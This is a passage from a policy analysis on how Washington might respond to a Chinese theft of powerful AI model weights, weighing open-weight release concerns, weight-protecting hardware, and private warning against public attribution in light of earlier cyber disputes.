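The main objection is that a rule against letting unknown groups obtain powerful weights could also prohibit open-weight releases, which are much of what Chinese AI companies do. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages American open-weight models. An agreement covering only stolen weights would avoid this conflict but would not restrict published models with the same abilities.

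Better security does not require Beijing's consent. *AI Security Priorities* describes hardware that could protect weights even while a model is in use. This would make a pledge less important, but it would not help with a model already stolen.

### Private warning or immediate publication

An American president who learned of a theft would have to choose between confronting Beijing in private and telling the public at once. A private warning would leave room for a bargain. Washington could ask Beijing not to share the model with companies or publish it, and to promise not to steal another. It could also set a date for imposing sanctions. Beijing could agree to general rules on guarding powerful models without admitting that it held a stolen one. A private warning would also protect intelligence sources, because American officials could choose what to show.

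Private warnings have a poor record, however. Washington's 2012 warning to Beijing brought only denials, and formal cyber talks did not begin until Mandiant published its report. The 2015 negotiations were largely private, but they took place only after Washington had brought public charges and threatened sanctions.

Secrecy might not last long enough for a negotiation anyway. Company engineers, investigators, intelligence officials and members of Congress would all know about the theft, and any of them might talk to a reporter. A 2023 rule from the US securities regulator also requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. If the story leaked, critics would accuse the president of hiding the theft to protect a summit, and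 he might have to punish Beijing more harshly than he had planned.

Immediate publication would avoid that accusation and warn other AI companies. It could also discourage Chinese companies from using the stolen model, since customers and governments abroad would be watching for it. But both leaders would have taken public positions before their officials had spoken to each other. Beijing might set a condition for further talks that Washington could not meet, as it did in 2014.

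Publicizing the theft is also a poor way to influence what happens to the stolen copy. After earlier thefts, the main purpose of going public was to prevent the next one. After a theft of weights, Washington would also want Beijing to guard the model it had already taken, and Beijing could not easily promise to do that if it had publicly denied having the model.

The government could immediately tell other AI companies how the thieves got in, without naming China, and privately give Beijing a short deadline. If that produced no result, it could publicly attribute the theft to China, make a specific demand and threaten a penalty. It would need a public statement ready from the first day in case the accusation leaked. Even this approach depends on detecting the theft early, because a warning that arrived a year later would concern a model that newer ones had probably overtaken.
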